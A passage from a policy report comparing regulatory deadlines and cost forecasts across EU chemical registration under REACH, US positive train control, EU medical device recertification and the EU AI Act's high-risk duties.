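| Reproduction, in animals | 2,135 | 73 | 183 |

The count stops two years before the last deadline, so the totals for simple tests were bound to rise. Studies of reproduction and unborn young allow a fairer comparison, because companies need them mainly for volumes whose deadlines had already passed. Even if every proposal led to one test, companies would have run only 12% of the forecast reproduction studies and 29% of the forecast studies on unborn young.

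Companies mostly relied on data they already had, submitting about 2.5 times as many old studies as new ones. They used read-across to fill at least one data gap for 63% of the 6,290 chemicals that ECHA analysed. The Commission had correctly expected companies to find substitutes for testing, but its 2003 estimate depended on computer prediction, which was the main source for only about 1% of chemicals in the long-term and reproductive health categories. Read-across supplied the data for 27%.

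More recent animal counts show how much of the forecasting error came from the number of chemicals and how much from the number of animals per chemical. Critics writing in *Nature* had forecast 54 million animals. *REACH out-numbered! The future of REACH and animal numbers* (2023) reports that the main long-term and reproductive tests had used about 2.9 million by December 2022, with tests for another 1.3 million on the way. These tests account for 92% of all the animals, according to *CAATs out the bag*, a summary by the toxicology consultancy bibra, so the total is about 4.6 million. The critics' forecast was nearly 12 times too high because they overestimated the number of chemicals by a factor of about three and the number of animals per chemical by a factor of nearly four. The official forecast of 9 million was about twice the total, with smaller errors in both numbers.

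Both sides used much the same test prices, so prices explain none of this. Laboratory price lists were probably the most dependable input in the estimate, but they could not show how much companies would spend negotiating over old studies or how often they would avoid a test altogether.

The outcome is also still provisional, because companies had only postponed some of the costs they seemed to have avoided by 2018. ECHA has rejected 75% of the read-across arguments it examined in compliance checks, and a rejected argument can mean a new test.

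### Whether the staged dates worked

The European Commission found that companies met the first two deadlines without major disruption to the market. The staged deadlines covered the largest volumes first and gave small producers 11 years to prepare. Of the 5,314 companies that registered for the 2018 deadline, 1,352 were small or medium-sized, according to ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018).

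Many of the dossiers that arrived on time were poor. The European Commission reports that over half failed to comply with the law's data requirements. That figure can only cover dossiers that ECHA had examined, and the rate for all dossiers may differ because the agency concentrates on chemicals of potential concern. The Commission blames the failures partly on the duty to avoid animal testing, which may push companies to use unjustified alternatives. Companies and authorities also judge hazards differently.

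The deadline gave companies little reason to do better. To get a registration number, a company had to pass a completeness check, which for years was an automated search for missing items. Gilbert reported in 2011 that companies had left gaps in their safety data and that regulators had done little to press them. The Commission's first review, in 2013, also found that many dossiers did not comply. ECHA's staff began checking completeness by hand only in June 2016, after two of the three deadlines had passed. The staged deadlines had given the agency a chance to learn from the first round before the second, but it was slow to do so.

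Once a company had its registration number, a fuller check was unlikely. ECHA aimed to check 5% of dossiers for compliance and carried out around 220 of these checks a year. There were 65,000 dossiers by December 2017, so reaching the target at that pace would take about 15 years. Companies had never updated about 64% of their dossiers, and half of the updates they made followed a direct request from ECHA.

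Disagreement over a test method caused further delay, even though the companies had filed on time. Between 2011 and 2014, ECHA referred 216 draft decisions on reproductive testing to the Commission because member states could not agree on how companies should do it. The Commission put the decisions on hold, changed the standard test in 2015 and told companies to submit new proposals. It was still finalising 183 decisions when it published its review in 2018.

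Staging by volume also left some dangerous chemicals until last. The early deadline for substances that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm covered only those already known to do so. A study for the Commission concluded that over 100 chemicals sold at 1 to 10 tonnes a year probably had such properties but had not been identified. They fell under the 2018 deadline and the lightest testing requirements.

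The European Commission compared the data available for a sample of chemicals with what was available in 2007 and found clear improvements. Registration led to stricter classification of more than 700 chemicals as causes of cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. Most of these changes seem to have come from a better understanding of hazardous components and impurities, and fewer from new tests.

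## Automatic braking on US railways

Congress ordered American railways to install positive train control (PTC), a system that brakes a train automatically when the crew fails to. It set a single deadline, 31 December 2015, for nearly all of them, although much of the equipment did not exist yet. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, had to certify each railway's system before the railway could use it in regular service. The railways therefore could not meet the deadline with an incomplete system and fix the gaps later, as companies could with their dossiers under REACH, and they finished five years late.

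Positive train control (PTC) connects a computer on the locomotive, by radio, to devices beside the track and to the dispatching office. The computer continually calculates the train's stopping distance. If the train is about to pass a red signal, break a speed limit, enter a work zone or run through a switch left in the wrong position, the computer warns the driver and then applies the brakes. PTC does not prevent collisions at road crossings or deaths of trespassers, which together account for 95% of rail deaths in the United States, according to *Positive Train Control* (2013) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO audits federal programmes for Congress and tracked this one from 2010 onward.

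### A date set before the technology was ready

Federal accident investigators had recommended automatic train control since 1969. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) told Congress in 1994 and again in 2004 that the safety benefits alone could not justify making it compulsory. FRA's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010) recounts that several railways tested versions of it but planned to install them very slowly because of the cost. The House and Senate had already passed different versions of a bill to require the technology, known as positive train control (PTC), when a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles ran a red signal on 12 September 2008 and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Congress passed the final bill within three weeks.

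The law covered main lines that carry passengers, and the largest railways' busy freight lines that carry any amount of certain toxic gases and liquids. It gave railways 18 months to submit plans and a little over seven years to have the system working.

That schedule depended on several things the railways did not yet have. Their trains routinely run on each other's track, so one company's locomotives had to communicate with another's signals, and nobody had written the technical standards for this. A joint project of FRA, the passenger railway Amtrak and others had tried to write them from 2001 to 2006 and failed. The railways also needed spectrum (the right to transmit on particular radio frequencies) and approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for their antennas. A few suppliers had to develop more than 20 major components and make enough of them for about 40 railways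 at once. Railway and supplier representatives told FRA that the dates would be difficult to meet, and FRA called them "very aggressive".

### The cost forecast

In its 2010 rule, FRA estimated the cost over 20 years at $13.2 billion or $9.5 billion, depending on how heavily it discounted future spending. Either way, the cost was about 20 times the safety benefits.

| FRA's 20-year estimate | Discounted at 3% a year | Discounted at 7% a year |
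|---|---|---|
| Central offices and development | $0.28 billion | $0.26 billion |
| Trackside equipment | $2.90 billion | $2.41 billion |
| Equipment on trains | $1.61 billion | $1.39 billion |
| Maintenance | $8.41 billion | $5.48 billion |
| Total cost | $13.21 billion | $9.55 billion |
| Safety benefits | $0.67 billion | $0.44 billion |

The low and high estimates were $6.7 billion and $22.5 billion. FRA also thought PTC might eventually save fuel and let more trains use the same track, but it left those gains out of the main estimate because they were too uncertain.

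Maintenance accounts for nearly two-thirds of the larger total, and FRA expected the railways to develop and install the system for about $4.8 billion. Five years later, 29 railways' estimates for installation totaled at least $11.1 billion, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015). Discounting explains only part of the gap. Even if the railways had spent all of it in 2020, discounting the $11.1 billion back to 2009 at 3% would leave about $8 billion. A larger network doesn't explain the gap either, since FRA removed about 10,000 miles of track from the rule in 2012.

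Railways had spent about $2.8 billion by the end of 2012, according to the Association of American Railroads, the freight industry's trade body. The later totals are forecasts. The association's figure for freight railways rose from about $8 billion in 2013 to over $9 billion in 2015, and the commuter railways' association raised its own from at least $2 billion to over $3.5 billion. Both groups were asking Congress for more time in those years, so they had a reason to emphasise the expense. GAO did not verify the 2013 freight figure.

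FRA's estimate relied mostly on a 1999 advisory committee report, which used a narrower definition of PTC that left out protection against misaligned switches. GAO could not reproduce some of the calculations. FRA officials replied that they had to work quickly and that nobody had objected to the figures during public comment. GAO doubted that FRA had published enough detail for anyone to object.

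The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) warned that a short schedule would raise costs, partly through overtime. It could not estimate the increase because it had no other schedule for comparison. The Government Accountability Office thought FRA should have analysed a longer schedule even though the law fixed the date. FRA expected the cost of equipping locomotives to depend least on the schedule, because crews could do the work during routine inspections. In practice, railways took locomotives out of service twice because they began installing equipment before the software was ready. One commuter railway said some of its costs for expertise and equipment had tripled, and another received bids four times its estimate.

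### Why the work ran late

Railways needed standards and components before they could test in the field, test results before they could submit a safety plan, and FRA's approval of that plan before they could put the system into regular service. GAO's *Rail Safety* (2010) warned that a delay in any step could delay everything after it, and the first step was already late. The largest freight railways had expected to finish about 40 common standards by July 2010, but only three were ready in August. The software was unfinished and the radios would not be in production until 2012.

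At the end of 2012, railways had installed about a third of the trackside units but had fully equipped less than 1% of the locomotives that needed upgrades. The longest delay was in the back office server, which passes information between dispatchers, trains and trackside equipment. In 2013 most large freight railways expected a final version in 2014, but it was still in final testing in September 2015. Only two companies made these servers, and only two made the on-board computers. Small railways waited behind large ones, and one could not get suppliers to return its calls until a large railway intervened.

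In 2013 the FCC learned that freight railways had put up about 10,000 antenna poles without the required environmental and historic reviews, which include notifying Native American tribes, and asked them to stop building. FRA officials had not foreseen the problem. The FCC and the railways agreed on a faster procedure in 2014 and the existing poles stayed up, but the railways told GAO that they had lost at least a year. Commuter railways also had trouble getting enough spectrum. The freight companies had jointly bought most of what they needed, while the FCC told commuter railways to buy or lease theirs from existing licence holders. By April 2015, more than half of the commuter railways still did not have enough.

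Testing then revealed two safety-critical defects in the on-board software, and trial running was suspended. One small railway found thousands of defects in its system. Fixing one component could mean changing and retesting others. Work on busy railways was also slow. One single-track commuter line could install equipment only on Sundays and in four-hour windows at night.

Many railways worried that FRA would become a bottleneck, as medical device certifiers in the EU later did. In 2013 FRA had ten specialists and a supervisor. Safety plans could exceed 5,000 pages, and FRA took about seven months to review the first. But in 2015 most railways were not yet far enough along to create a backlog, and FRA officials said there was none.

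FRA told Congress in August 2012 that most railways would probably miss the deadline. It knew less about which railways were falling behind and why, because the annual reports it collected did not consistently describe the problems each one faced. Bills to extend the deadline failed in Congress.

### The 2015 extension

By September 2015, 20 of the 29 railways that GAO interviewed expected to finish one to five years late, and three had no completion date. FRA planned to start issuing fines on 1 January 2016, including $25,000 for wilfully failing to complete a section of track. Railways also feared greater liability if an unequipped train crashed.

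That May, an Amtrak train had derailed at high speed in Philadelphia, on track where PTC was not yet working, and eight people died. METRO Magazine's *GAO* (2015) reported that efforts to extend the deadline stalled after the crash. Railways then warned Congress that without an extension they would probably have to shut down traffic on major corridors. The threat was credible because running unequipped trains after the deadline would have broken the law.

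Almost every railway GAO interviewed wanted an extension, but they disagreed about its form. Fourteen wanted one new date for everyone, mainly because railways that share track need to finish together. Nine wanted FRA to decide case by case, and some worried that a general extension would let others delay. FRA had been asking for case-by-case authority since 2012.

Congress combined the two approaches in a law signed on 29 October 2015, two months before the deadline. Reyes (2018), testifying for FRA, explained that the law gave every railway until at least the end of 2018 and obliged FRA to grant up to two more years to any railway that met set conditions. To qualify, a railway had to have installed all its hardware, acquired its spectrum and trained its staff, and had to show progress in running the system. The U.S. Department of Transportation lists a stricter test for Amtrak and the largest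 freight railways, which needed PTC in operation or in approved trial service on most of the required network. Smaller railways generally needed to have started trials on one part of their network. Each applicant also had to submit a schedule ending no later than 2020 and certify in writing that it would comply.

The new law also dealt with FRA's lack of information. Each railway had to file a revised plan stating how much hardware it would install and how many employees it would train by the end of each year, and then report its progress annually. FRA could fine a railway that missed these milestones.

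About half of the 40 railways were still installing equipment in June 2018, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2018). Three months before the 2018 deadline, the committee chairman, John Thune, told a U.S. Senate (2018) hearing that nine commuter railways were at risk of failing to qualify for the extra two years. But on 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required route miles and that it had certified the system of every railway that owned the track.

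### Whether the first date was a mistake

The 2015 deadline was unrealistic for the system the freight railways were developing. BNSF, one of the four largest, had worked on PTC since 2003 and in 2013 was the only one of the four that expected to finish on time, but by 2015 it no longer expected to. Better planning by the FCC and the railways might have saved the year lost on antennas, but the server would still have been in testing just before the deadline.

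The deadline was more realistic for railways that could use a system other than the freight one. Five railways told GAO in 2015 that they would finish equipping their own track on time, and four of them were not installing the freight system. Amtrak expected to equip most of its own track between Washington and Boston with technology it had first installed there in 2000. Seven years may therefore have been enough to extend a working system, but it was not enough to develop a new one, make it work across 40 companies and install it nationwide.

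On the other side, the record supports the argument that railways would have built little without a legal requirement, but not clearly that they needed the 2015 deadline. After four decades of recommendations, Amtrak had PTC on about 260 miles of its own track in 2010, and the big freight railways had only pilot installations. Under the mandate, the number of freight locomotives at least partly equipped rose from 2,623 in 2011 to 13,110 at the end of 2014. A law with a 2018 or 2020 deadline might have produced the same growth, or railways might have started later. Several railways told GAO in 2015 that an extension would not change their plans. This suggests that technical problems were limiting progress by then, although companies seeking an extension had good reason to make that claim.

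The early deadline also led most railways to add PTC on top of their existing signals, which they thought was the more feasible way to meet it. A more advanced version could have increased capacity and saved fuel, but no American railway was installing it, partly because of the deadlines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018). This made it harder to obtain some of the business benefits that might have offset the cost.

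By FRA's figures, each year of delay cost only about $45 million in lost safety benefits. But FRA valued a life at $6 million, so the eight deaths in Philadelphia alone come to $48 million. Congress could have reduced the cost of delay by authorizing FRA to let railways use PTC on finished lines before it had reviewed their full safety plans. FRA had asked for this authority in 2012, and GAO supported the request in 2013.

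## Certifying medical devices in the EU

EU manufacturers of medical devices faced a shortage of certifiers, which American railways had feared but did not experience. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which EU lawmakers adopted in April 2017, set stricter rules for products from syringes to heart valves and required manufacturers to certify existing devices again. It also required the certifiers to qualify again. These are called notified bodies, organisations that an EU country has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Manufacturers therefore had to wait for notified bodies to be approved before their devices could be assessed. Lawmakers have since moved the final deadline for most existing devices from 2024 to 2027 or 2028.

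### How one device gets its certificate

To certify an artificial hip it already sells, a company first works out the hip's risk class. The EU has four main classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), and artificial hips belong in class III, the highest. The company then updates its quality management system (its documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products) and compiles a technical file with clinical evidence that the hip is safe and works.

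Next, the company applies to a notified body whose designation covers that type of device. The body checks that the application is complete and signs a written agreement with the company. This takes less than two months in 65% of cases, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a European Commission-funded survey of all the notified bodies.

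The notified body then audits the quality management system, reviews the file on the hip and sends the company questions. If it is satisfied with the answers, it issues one certificate for the system and another for the product, and the company can sell the hip under the new rules. Many lower-risk devices need only the system certificate. Some products need an extra step, such as devices that contain a medicine, for which the notified body must consult a medicines authority. By February 2026, the 1,175 applications of this kind had led to only 387 certificates.

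Among notified bodies that had issued both certificates together, 51% typically took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract, and 41% took longer. For the system certificate alone, 62% took 13 to 18 months and 30% took six to 12. Each notified body counts equally in these percentages, whether it has issued a handful of certificates or thousands.

### The original dates and the extensions

The MDR was due to apply from 26 May 2020. Devices with certificates under the older EU directives could stay on sale until those certificates expired or until 26 May 2024, whichever came first. In 2020 lawmakers postponed the start by a year because of the COVID-19 pandemic but kept the 2024 date, which cut the overlap between the old and new rules from four years to three.

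Designating notified bodies had already used up much of the time, taking 842 days on average according to data from December 2021. At that pace, a body that applied on the day lawmakers adopted the MDR would have qualified in about July 2019. If its first assessments then took 13 to 18 months, it would have issued its first certificates between August 2020 and January 2021, after the law's original start date.

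The medical device industry lobbied for relief for a year before health ministers backed urgent action, as Citeline's *Council Of EU Supports Urgent MDR Action By European Commission* reported. Lawmakers then amended the MDR in March 2023. Their aim was to stop devices from becoming unavailable to patients because manufacturers could not certify them in time, according to the Council of the EU's *Council takes action to mitigate risk of medical devices shortage*. The new dates depend on the device:

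| Existing device | New deadline |
|---|---|
| Class III implants custom-made for one patient | 26 May 2026 |
| Other class III devices and most class IIb implants | 31 December 2027 |
| Other class IIb devices, class IIa devices, and class I devices that are sterile or measure something | 31 December 2028 |
| Devices that need a notified body for the first time | 31 December 2028 |

The first date comes from DLA Piper's *Extended transition period gives medical device industry extra time to comply*, and the others come from *Important notification* (2023) by ANMDMR, the Romanian regulator. Some simple class IIb implants, such as staples, screws and dental fillings, have until 2028. Lawmakers also removed the limits on how long distributors could keep selling old stock, but they did not relax the safety requirements.

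Manufacturers could use the extended 2027 and 2028 deadlines only if they met the conditions listed in Mondaq's *Extension to EU MDR transition periods finalised*. The device had to keep meeting the old rules, pose no unacceptable risk, and undergo no significant change in its design or purpose. By 26 May 2024, the manufacturer needed an MDR-compliant quality management system and had to have applied for certification of the device or a replacement for it. The manufacturer then had until 26 September 2024 to sign a written agreement with a notified body.

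A manufacturer that applied at the last moment therefore had four months to get another party's signature. In the Austrian institute's survey, about 18% of applications took more than three months to reach that stage, and over 5% took more than six.

Blood tests and other in vitro diagnostics fall under a companion law with its own deadlines, which lawmakers extended in 2022 and again in 2024. The 2024 amendment also required manufacturers to give advance warning of supply interruptions, according to Citeline's *MDR/IVDR Amending Document Finally Adopted*.

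### When the shortfall became visible

The European Commission began counting MDR applications and certificates in February 2021, three months before the law applied. Those counts are enough for the queue calculation used earlier for AI assessors, which divides the assessments still to do by the number completed each month:

| Count | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Certificates per month since previous count | Months needed to clear the queue | Months left until 26 May 2024 |
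|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 2,721 | 340 | 39 | 62 | 36 |
| September 2021 | 3,920 | 502 | 41 | 84 | 32 |
| April 2022 | 6,188 | 1,069 | 81 | 63 | 25 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 154 | 40 | 19 |

On these figures, the shortfall was visible in the month the law began to apply, 22 months before lawmakers changed the deadline. Officials had some reason to discount the first result, since it rested on only 116 certificates in three months and output was bound to rise as more notified bodies qualified. By April 2022 output had doubled, but at that rate the queue would still have taken more than five years to clear, and the deadline was 25 months away.

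The calculation was too pessimistic about the firms already in the queue. Notified bodies had received 8,120 applications by October 2022, and the total number of certificates passed that figure between February and June 2024. That took 16 to 20 months, about half the predicted 40, although some of the certificates were reissues. The larger problem was that the calculation left out firms that had not yet applied. By June 2024, notified bodies had received 25,987 applications, more than three times as many as in October 2022. Just after the amendment, the Italian law firm Portolano Cavallo (2023) cited an estimate that did include these firms. By that estimate, replacing all the old certificates at the rate of the time would have taken until December 2027.

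The number of notified bodies was a poor guide to capacity. It rose from 39 in March 2023 to 53 in February 2026, including bodies designated under either the MDR or the diagnostics law. Over roughly the same period, the number of MDR certificates issued rose from about 190 a month to about 490, so output per notified body nearly doubled, from about five certificates a month to nine. Some of the new bodies had contributed little. By February 2026, five of the 52 bodies designated under the MDR had not yet issued a certificate for a quality management system.

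### Whether the new dates will hold

By the end of February 2026, notified bodies had received 32,898 applications and issued 18,010 certificates. At the previous year's average of 486 certificates a month, they would clear the difference of 14,888 in about 31 months, in September 2028. That is nine months after the deadline for the riskiest devices and three months before the deadline for the rest. Notified bodies could still meet both deadlines by assessing the riskiest devices first.

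Excluding changes and reissues gives a much worse result. The applications include 9,724 requests to change certificates that notified bodies had already issued under the MDR, and nearly half of the certificates are reissues. Without these, there were about 23,200 applications for new certificates and 9,664 first-time certificates, which leaves a queue of about 13,500 applications. Notified bodies reported only about 2,350 more first-time certificates in February 2026 than a year earlier. At that pace, the queue would last nearly six years, until late 2031.

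This second estimate is probably too high. The application totals still include applications that notified bodies refused or manufacturers withdrew, and some are for new devices that have no old certificate to replace. A few notified bodies also revised their counts of first-time certificates downwards during the year, which makes the pace look slower than it was. But the first estimate is probably too low, because it counts quick reissues as progress in clearing the queue. Lawmakers would need to know how many existing devices are still waiting to judge whether 2028 is realistic, and the published totals do not show this.

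Another surge in output would help, but there is little sign of one. Team-NB is an association whose members make up most of the notified bodies. Its *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) shows that members issued about 4,800 MDR certificates in 2024 and 4,300 in 2025, even though two more notified bodies had joined the association.

### Costs and withdrawn products

The regular counts from notified bodies cover applications, certificates and time, but not prices. Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules* reports that in December 2025 the EU published draft rules on notified bodies' timelines, price quotations and cost transparency. Such rules would make it easier for manufacturers to compare prices and for officials to estimate a unit cost.

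The European Commission expects its proposed reform of the MDR and the diagnostics law to cut costs by €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs, according to EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025). This is a forecast by the institution that wants the reform, and it covers only the costs the Commission thinks it can remove, not the total cost of the present rules.

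The main evidence on withdrawals comes from a study of the industry that the consultancy EY did for the Commission. It found that more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their product range to cope with the two laws, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. The figure is a share of companies, so a firm that dropped one catheter out of 200 counts the same as one that dropped half its catalogue. Manufacturers also retire old products routinely, and the baseline should include those withdrawals. Not every withdrawal is a loss to patients, because some devices may have lacked the clinical evidence that the MDR was meant to demand.

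### Did the extensions reward waiting?

Critics of the extensions can point out that manufacturers applied late. More than two-thirds of the applications that notified bodies had received by June 2024 arrived after October 2022, when the law was already five years old. Manufacturers also responded strongly to the application deadline, submitting about 2,900 applications in May and June 2024 but only about 800 in July and August.

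Many applications were also incomplete. In February 2026, 38 of the 52 notified bodies estimated that at most half of the submissions they received had all the necessary documents. According to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of a 2025 survey, manufacturers accounted for an average of 58% of the process time and notified bodies for 42%.

Waiting was also profitable. A manufacturer that certified a syringe under the MDR in May 2021 paid for its audits and clinical evidence up to seven and a half years before a competitor had to finish the same work. Even companies that didn't intend to apply for MDR certification could keep selling until 26 May 2024 if their old certificate was due to expire after 20 March 2023, according to Casus Consulting's *EU Commission Q&A MDR extension*.

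One argument against blaming manufacturers for the delays is that many could not have applied much earlier, because too few notified bodies had qualified and some could not assess every type of device. Even in February 2026, the most common reason for refusing an application was that the device fell outside the notified body's designation (30% of the reasons given). Notified bodies cited their own lack of resources in only about 6% of cases, but that figure excludes manufacturers they turned away before a formal application. The surveys also rely on the accounts of notified bodies, which have an interest in attributing delays to manufacturers. Even on their figures, the 42% share amounts to five to eight months of a 13- to 18-month assessment.

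Keeping the 2024 deadline would also have hurt patients along with the late applicants. Hospitals would have lost devices they had used for years, and a manufacturer's lateness is weak evidence that its device is unsafe.

The shortage justified an extension, but it did not require one this generous to late applicants. In March 2023, lawmakers set the application deadline 14 months ahead, so a manufacturer that had not yet started could still qualify for the same extra years as one that had applied in 2021. They could have given later applicants a shorter extension, which would have kept devices on sale while favouring firms that had started early. But late applicants would then have been at the back of the queue with the least time, and some would probably have needed another extension.

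### The proposed reform

According to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*, the repeated extensions were not enough to solve the remaining problems. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the rules. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) explains that the proposal would simplify procedures for some low-risk devices and set time limits for conformity assessments. A time limit would make the wait more predictable, but notified bodies can meet it only if they have enough staff or less to check. If the limit started only when a contract was signed, they could also avoid missing it by delaying the signing.

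In June 2026 member states supported the aim of simplification but wanted adjustments, according to Agence Europe's *Medical devices*. The European Parliament's public health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. Health ministers agreed on the member states' position on 8 December 2026, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a common text before the reform can become law.

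TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection companies, some of which are notified bodies, criticised the ministers' position the same day. In *Medizinprodukte*, it warned that fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI would leave gaps, and proposed reserving lighter and cheaper assessments for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety. Its members sell the checks that the reform would cut, but its proposal would also shorten the queue, since notified bodies would spend less time on the manufacturers least likely to fail.

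## High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, regulates some AI systems much as the EU regulates medical devices. The maker of a system that the law classes as high-risk must test it, document it and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. Makers of general-purpose AI models have separate duties. The main cost estimate dates from 2021, when nobody had written the technical standards that would define a passing test. By July 2026 only one of those standards was ready, and lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties six days before the first of them were due to begin.

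### What the law requires

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that EU safety law covers and that needs a third-party assessment, as many medical devices do. Or it may be a stand-alone system with a use that the Act lists. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of fields on the list. The list covers only particular uses within each field. Software that assesses students can be high-risk, for instance, but software that plans school timetables is not.

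The maker of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of the data used to train and test it, and keep technical documentation and logs. The maker must also give users adequate instructions, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. Finally, the maker needs a quality management system and must keep monitoring the product after sale.

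Most makers of stand-alone systems carry out their own conformity assessment. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Makers of regulated products add the AI checks to the assessment the product already needs, which may involve a notified body.

### The 2021 cost estimate

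The European Commission hired the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to estimate what these duties would cost. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) calculated the cost per "AI unit", defined as €170,000 of development spending. A system that cost €340,000 to develop counts as two units, so they assumed that compliance would cost twice as much as for one unit. This makes it easy to calculate national or European totals from market forecasts. But it probably understates the burden on cheap systems, because reading the law takes as long for a €20,000 system as for a €2 million one.

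The compliance cost estimates for five proposed requirements were made by listing the tasks involved, estimating the time for each with the help of standard tables from the German government, and valuing staff time at €32 an hour.

| Requirement | Staff hours per unit | Total cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | 37 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 |
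| Human oversight | 27 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €29,277 |

The 343 hours cost €10,977. The other €18,300 pays for a fifth of a year's work by an extra employee (€12,800), outside security testing (€5,000) and additional data (€500). The total is 17.2% of €170,000, and critics of the law later quoted this figure as a 17% overhead.

Testing falls mainly under the robustness and accuracy requirement, which is the most expensive. The maker has to choose a measure of accuracy, calculate it, explain it in terms a layperson can follow, and buy outside data to check it. It then has to attack the system with inputs designed to fool it, bring in outside experts, and test the system in real conditions. For all of this, Renda and colleagues allowed 79 hours of staff time, a twentieth of a data scientist's year, and the €5,000 for security testers. The €5,000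 is slightly low, since their own assumptions of 30 hours at €200 an hour come to €6,000.

Most of the experts at the study's workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. They also suggested that testing could cost more than expected, at least in the first years, because no common procedures existed. Doubling the wage for all staff time, including the extra employee, would raise the cost per unit to about €53,000, or 31% of development spending. The estimate also excludes the fees of outside lawyers and consultants, which Renda and colleagues thought would vary too much between firms.

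### How the study set its baseline

The 17% figure is based on the assumption that firms do none of the required work already. To correct for this, Renda and colleagues assumed that the best-prepared sector, information technology, already did half of the work. They ranked the other 16 sectors by how intensively each used data, and assumed that firms in less data-intensive sectors were less prepared. Transport firms, for example, would save only about 6% of the cost.

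The resulting discount rose from 9% for 2020 to 36% for 2025, because Renda and colleagues expected the other sectors to catch up. The 2025 discount cut the cost per unit to €18,629. They expected most of the progress from 2023 onwards, assuming the law would be enacted in 2022, and attributed some of it to firms getting used to their new obligations. Such learning lowers costs, but it isn't strictly part of a baseline, because it would not happen without the law.

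The estimate of the EU total starts from market forecasts. The higher forecast put EU spending on AI in 2025 at €66.3 billion, or about 390,000 units. At €29,277 per unit, compliance would cost €11.4 billion. Accounting for the baseline reduces this to €7.3 billion, and assuming that only 10% of AI systems are high-risk reduces it to €726 million. With the same adjustments, the lower forecast gives a total of €347 million.

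### The cost of certification

Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of conformity assessment separately. Having a notified body examine a single product would cost €16,800 to €23,000, depending on whether the product already needed an assessment under another law. They assumed that every high-risk system would be examined this way, which would add €727 million in 2025 and double the higher total. The €727 million is probably too high for the law as adopted, since most makers of stand-alone systems can assess themselves.

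A quality management system is a much bigger expense for a small firm. For a company that has none, the study gives an upfront cost of €193,000 to €330,000 and a further €71,400 a year. The upfront figure includes:

- €80,100 to €160,100 to set up the system
- €65,100 to €97,650 for outside audits
- €30,000 for an information security system
- €13,000 to €37,500 to document the first product and have a notified body review it

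Staff training and paperwork make up the rest. The yearly cost covers one full-time employee (€62,400) and an audit (€9,000). A company that only needs to upgrade an existing system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 upfront.

These figures came largely from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips, who described a firm with 100 employees launching one medical device. Six of 11 respondents at the workshop considered them the most realistic estimates. A firm that assesses itself would not need the audits or the notified body's review, which would reduce the upfront cost to about €125,000 to €225,000. A firm with ten products can also spread most of the cost across them.

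### The €31 billion claim

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposed law, used the same study to estimate a far higher total. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller also predicted that a typical small or medium-sized firm would pay up to €400,000 for a high-risk system, and that AI investment would fall by almost 20%.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that the €31 billion figure left out two steps of the original calculation, which excluded work firms already do and counted only high-risk systems. The arithmetic supports CEPS. Under the study's higher market forecast, the EU would spend €182 billion on AI from 2021 to 2025, and 17.2% of that is €31.3 billion. The law would cost that much only if it covered every AI system and no firm had already done any of the required work.

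Applying different assumptions to the same forecast shows how much each step matters:

| Share of AI spending covered | Five-year cost, no baseline | Five-year cost, study's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 50% | €15.7 billion | €12.1 billion |
| 33% | €10.3 billion | €8.0 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion | €3.6 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |
| 5% | €1.6 billion | €1.2 billion |

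The two sides were therefore about €29 billion apart, mostly because they disagreed about what share of AI systems the law would cover. Limiting the law to 10% of systems divides the total by ten, while adjusting for the baseline divides it by only 1.3. Mueller argued that the Act would designate more than a third of the economy's non-financial sectors, by value, as high-risk. CEPS pointed out that the law covers specific applications within those sectors, so a sector's value is a poor guide to how much of its AI is high-risk.

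CEPS was right about this, but its own 10% was also an assumption. The Commission expected 5–15% of systems to be high-risk, and Renda and colleagues acknowledged that the true share was unknown. A survey of start-ups later put it at 33–50%. Start-ups may not be typical, and a share of systems is not the same as a share of spending, but even half the survey's figure would be above the Commission's range. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the Commission had still released only draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

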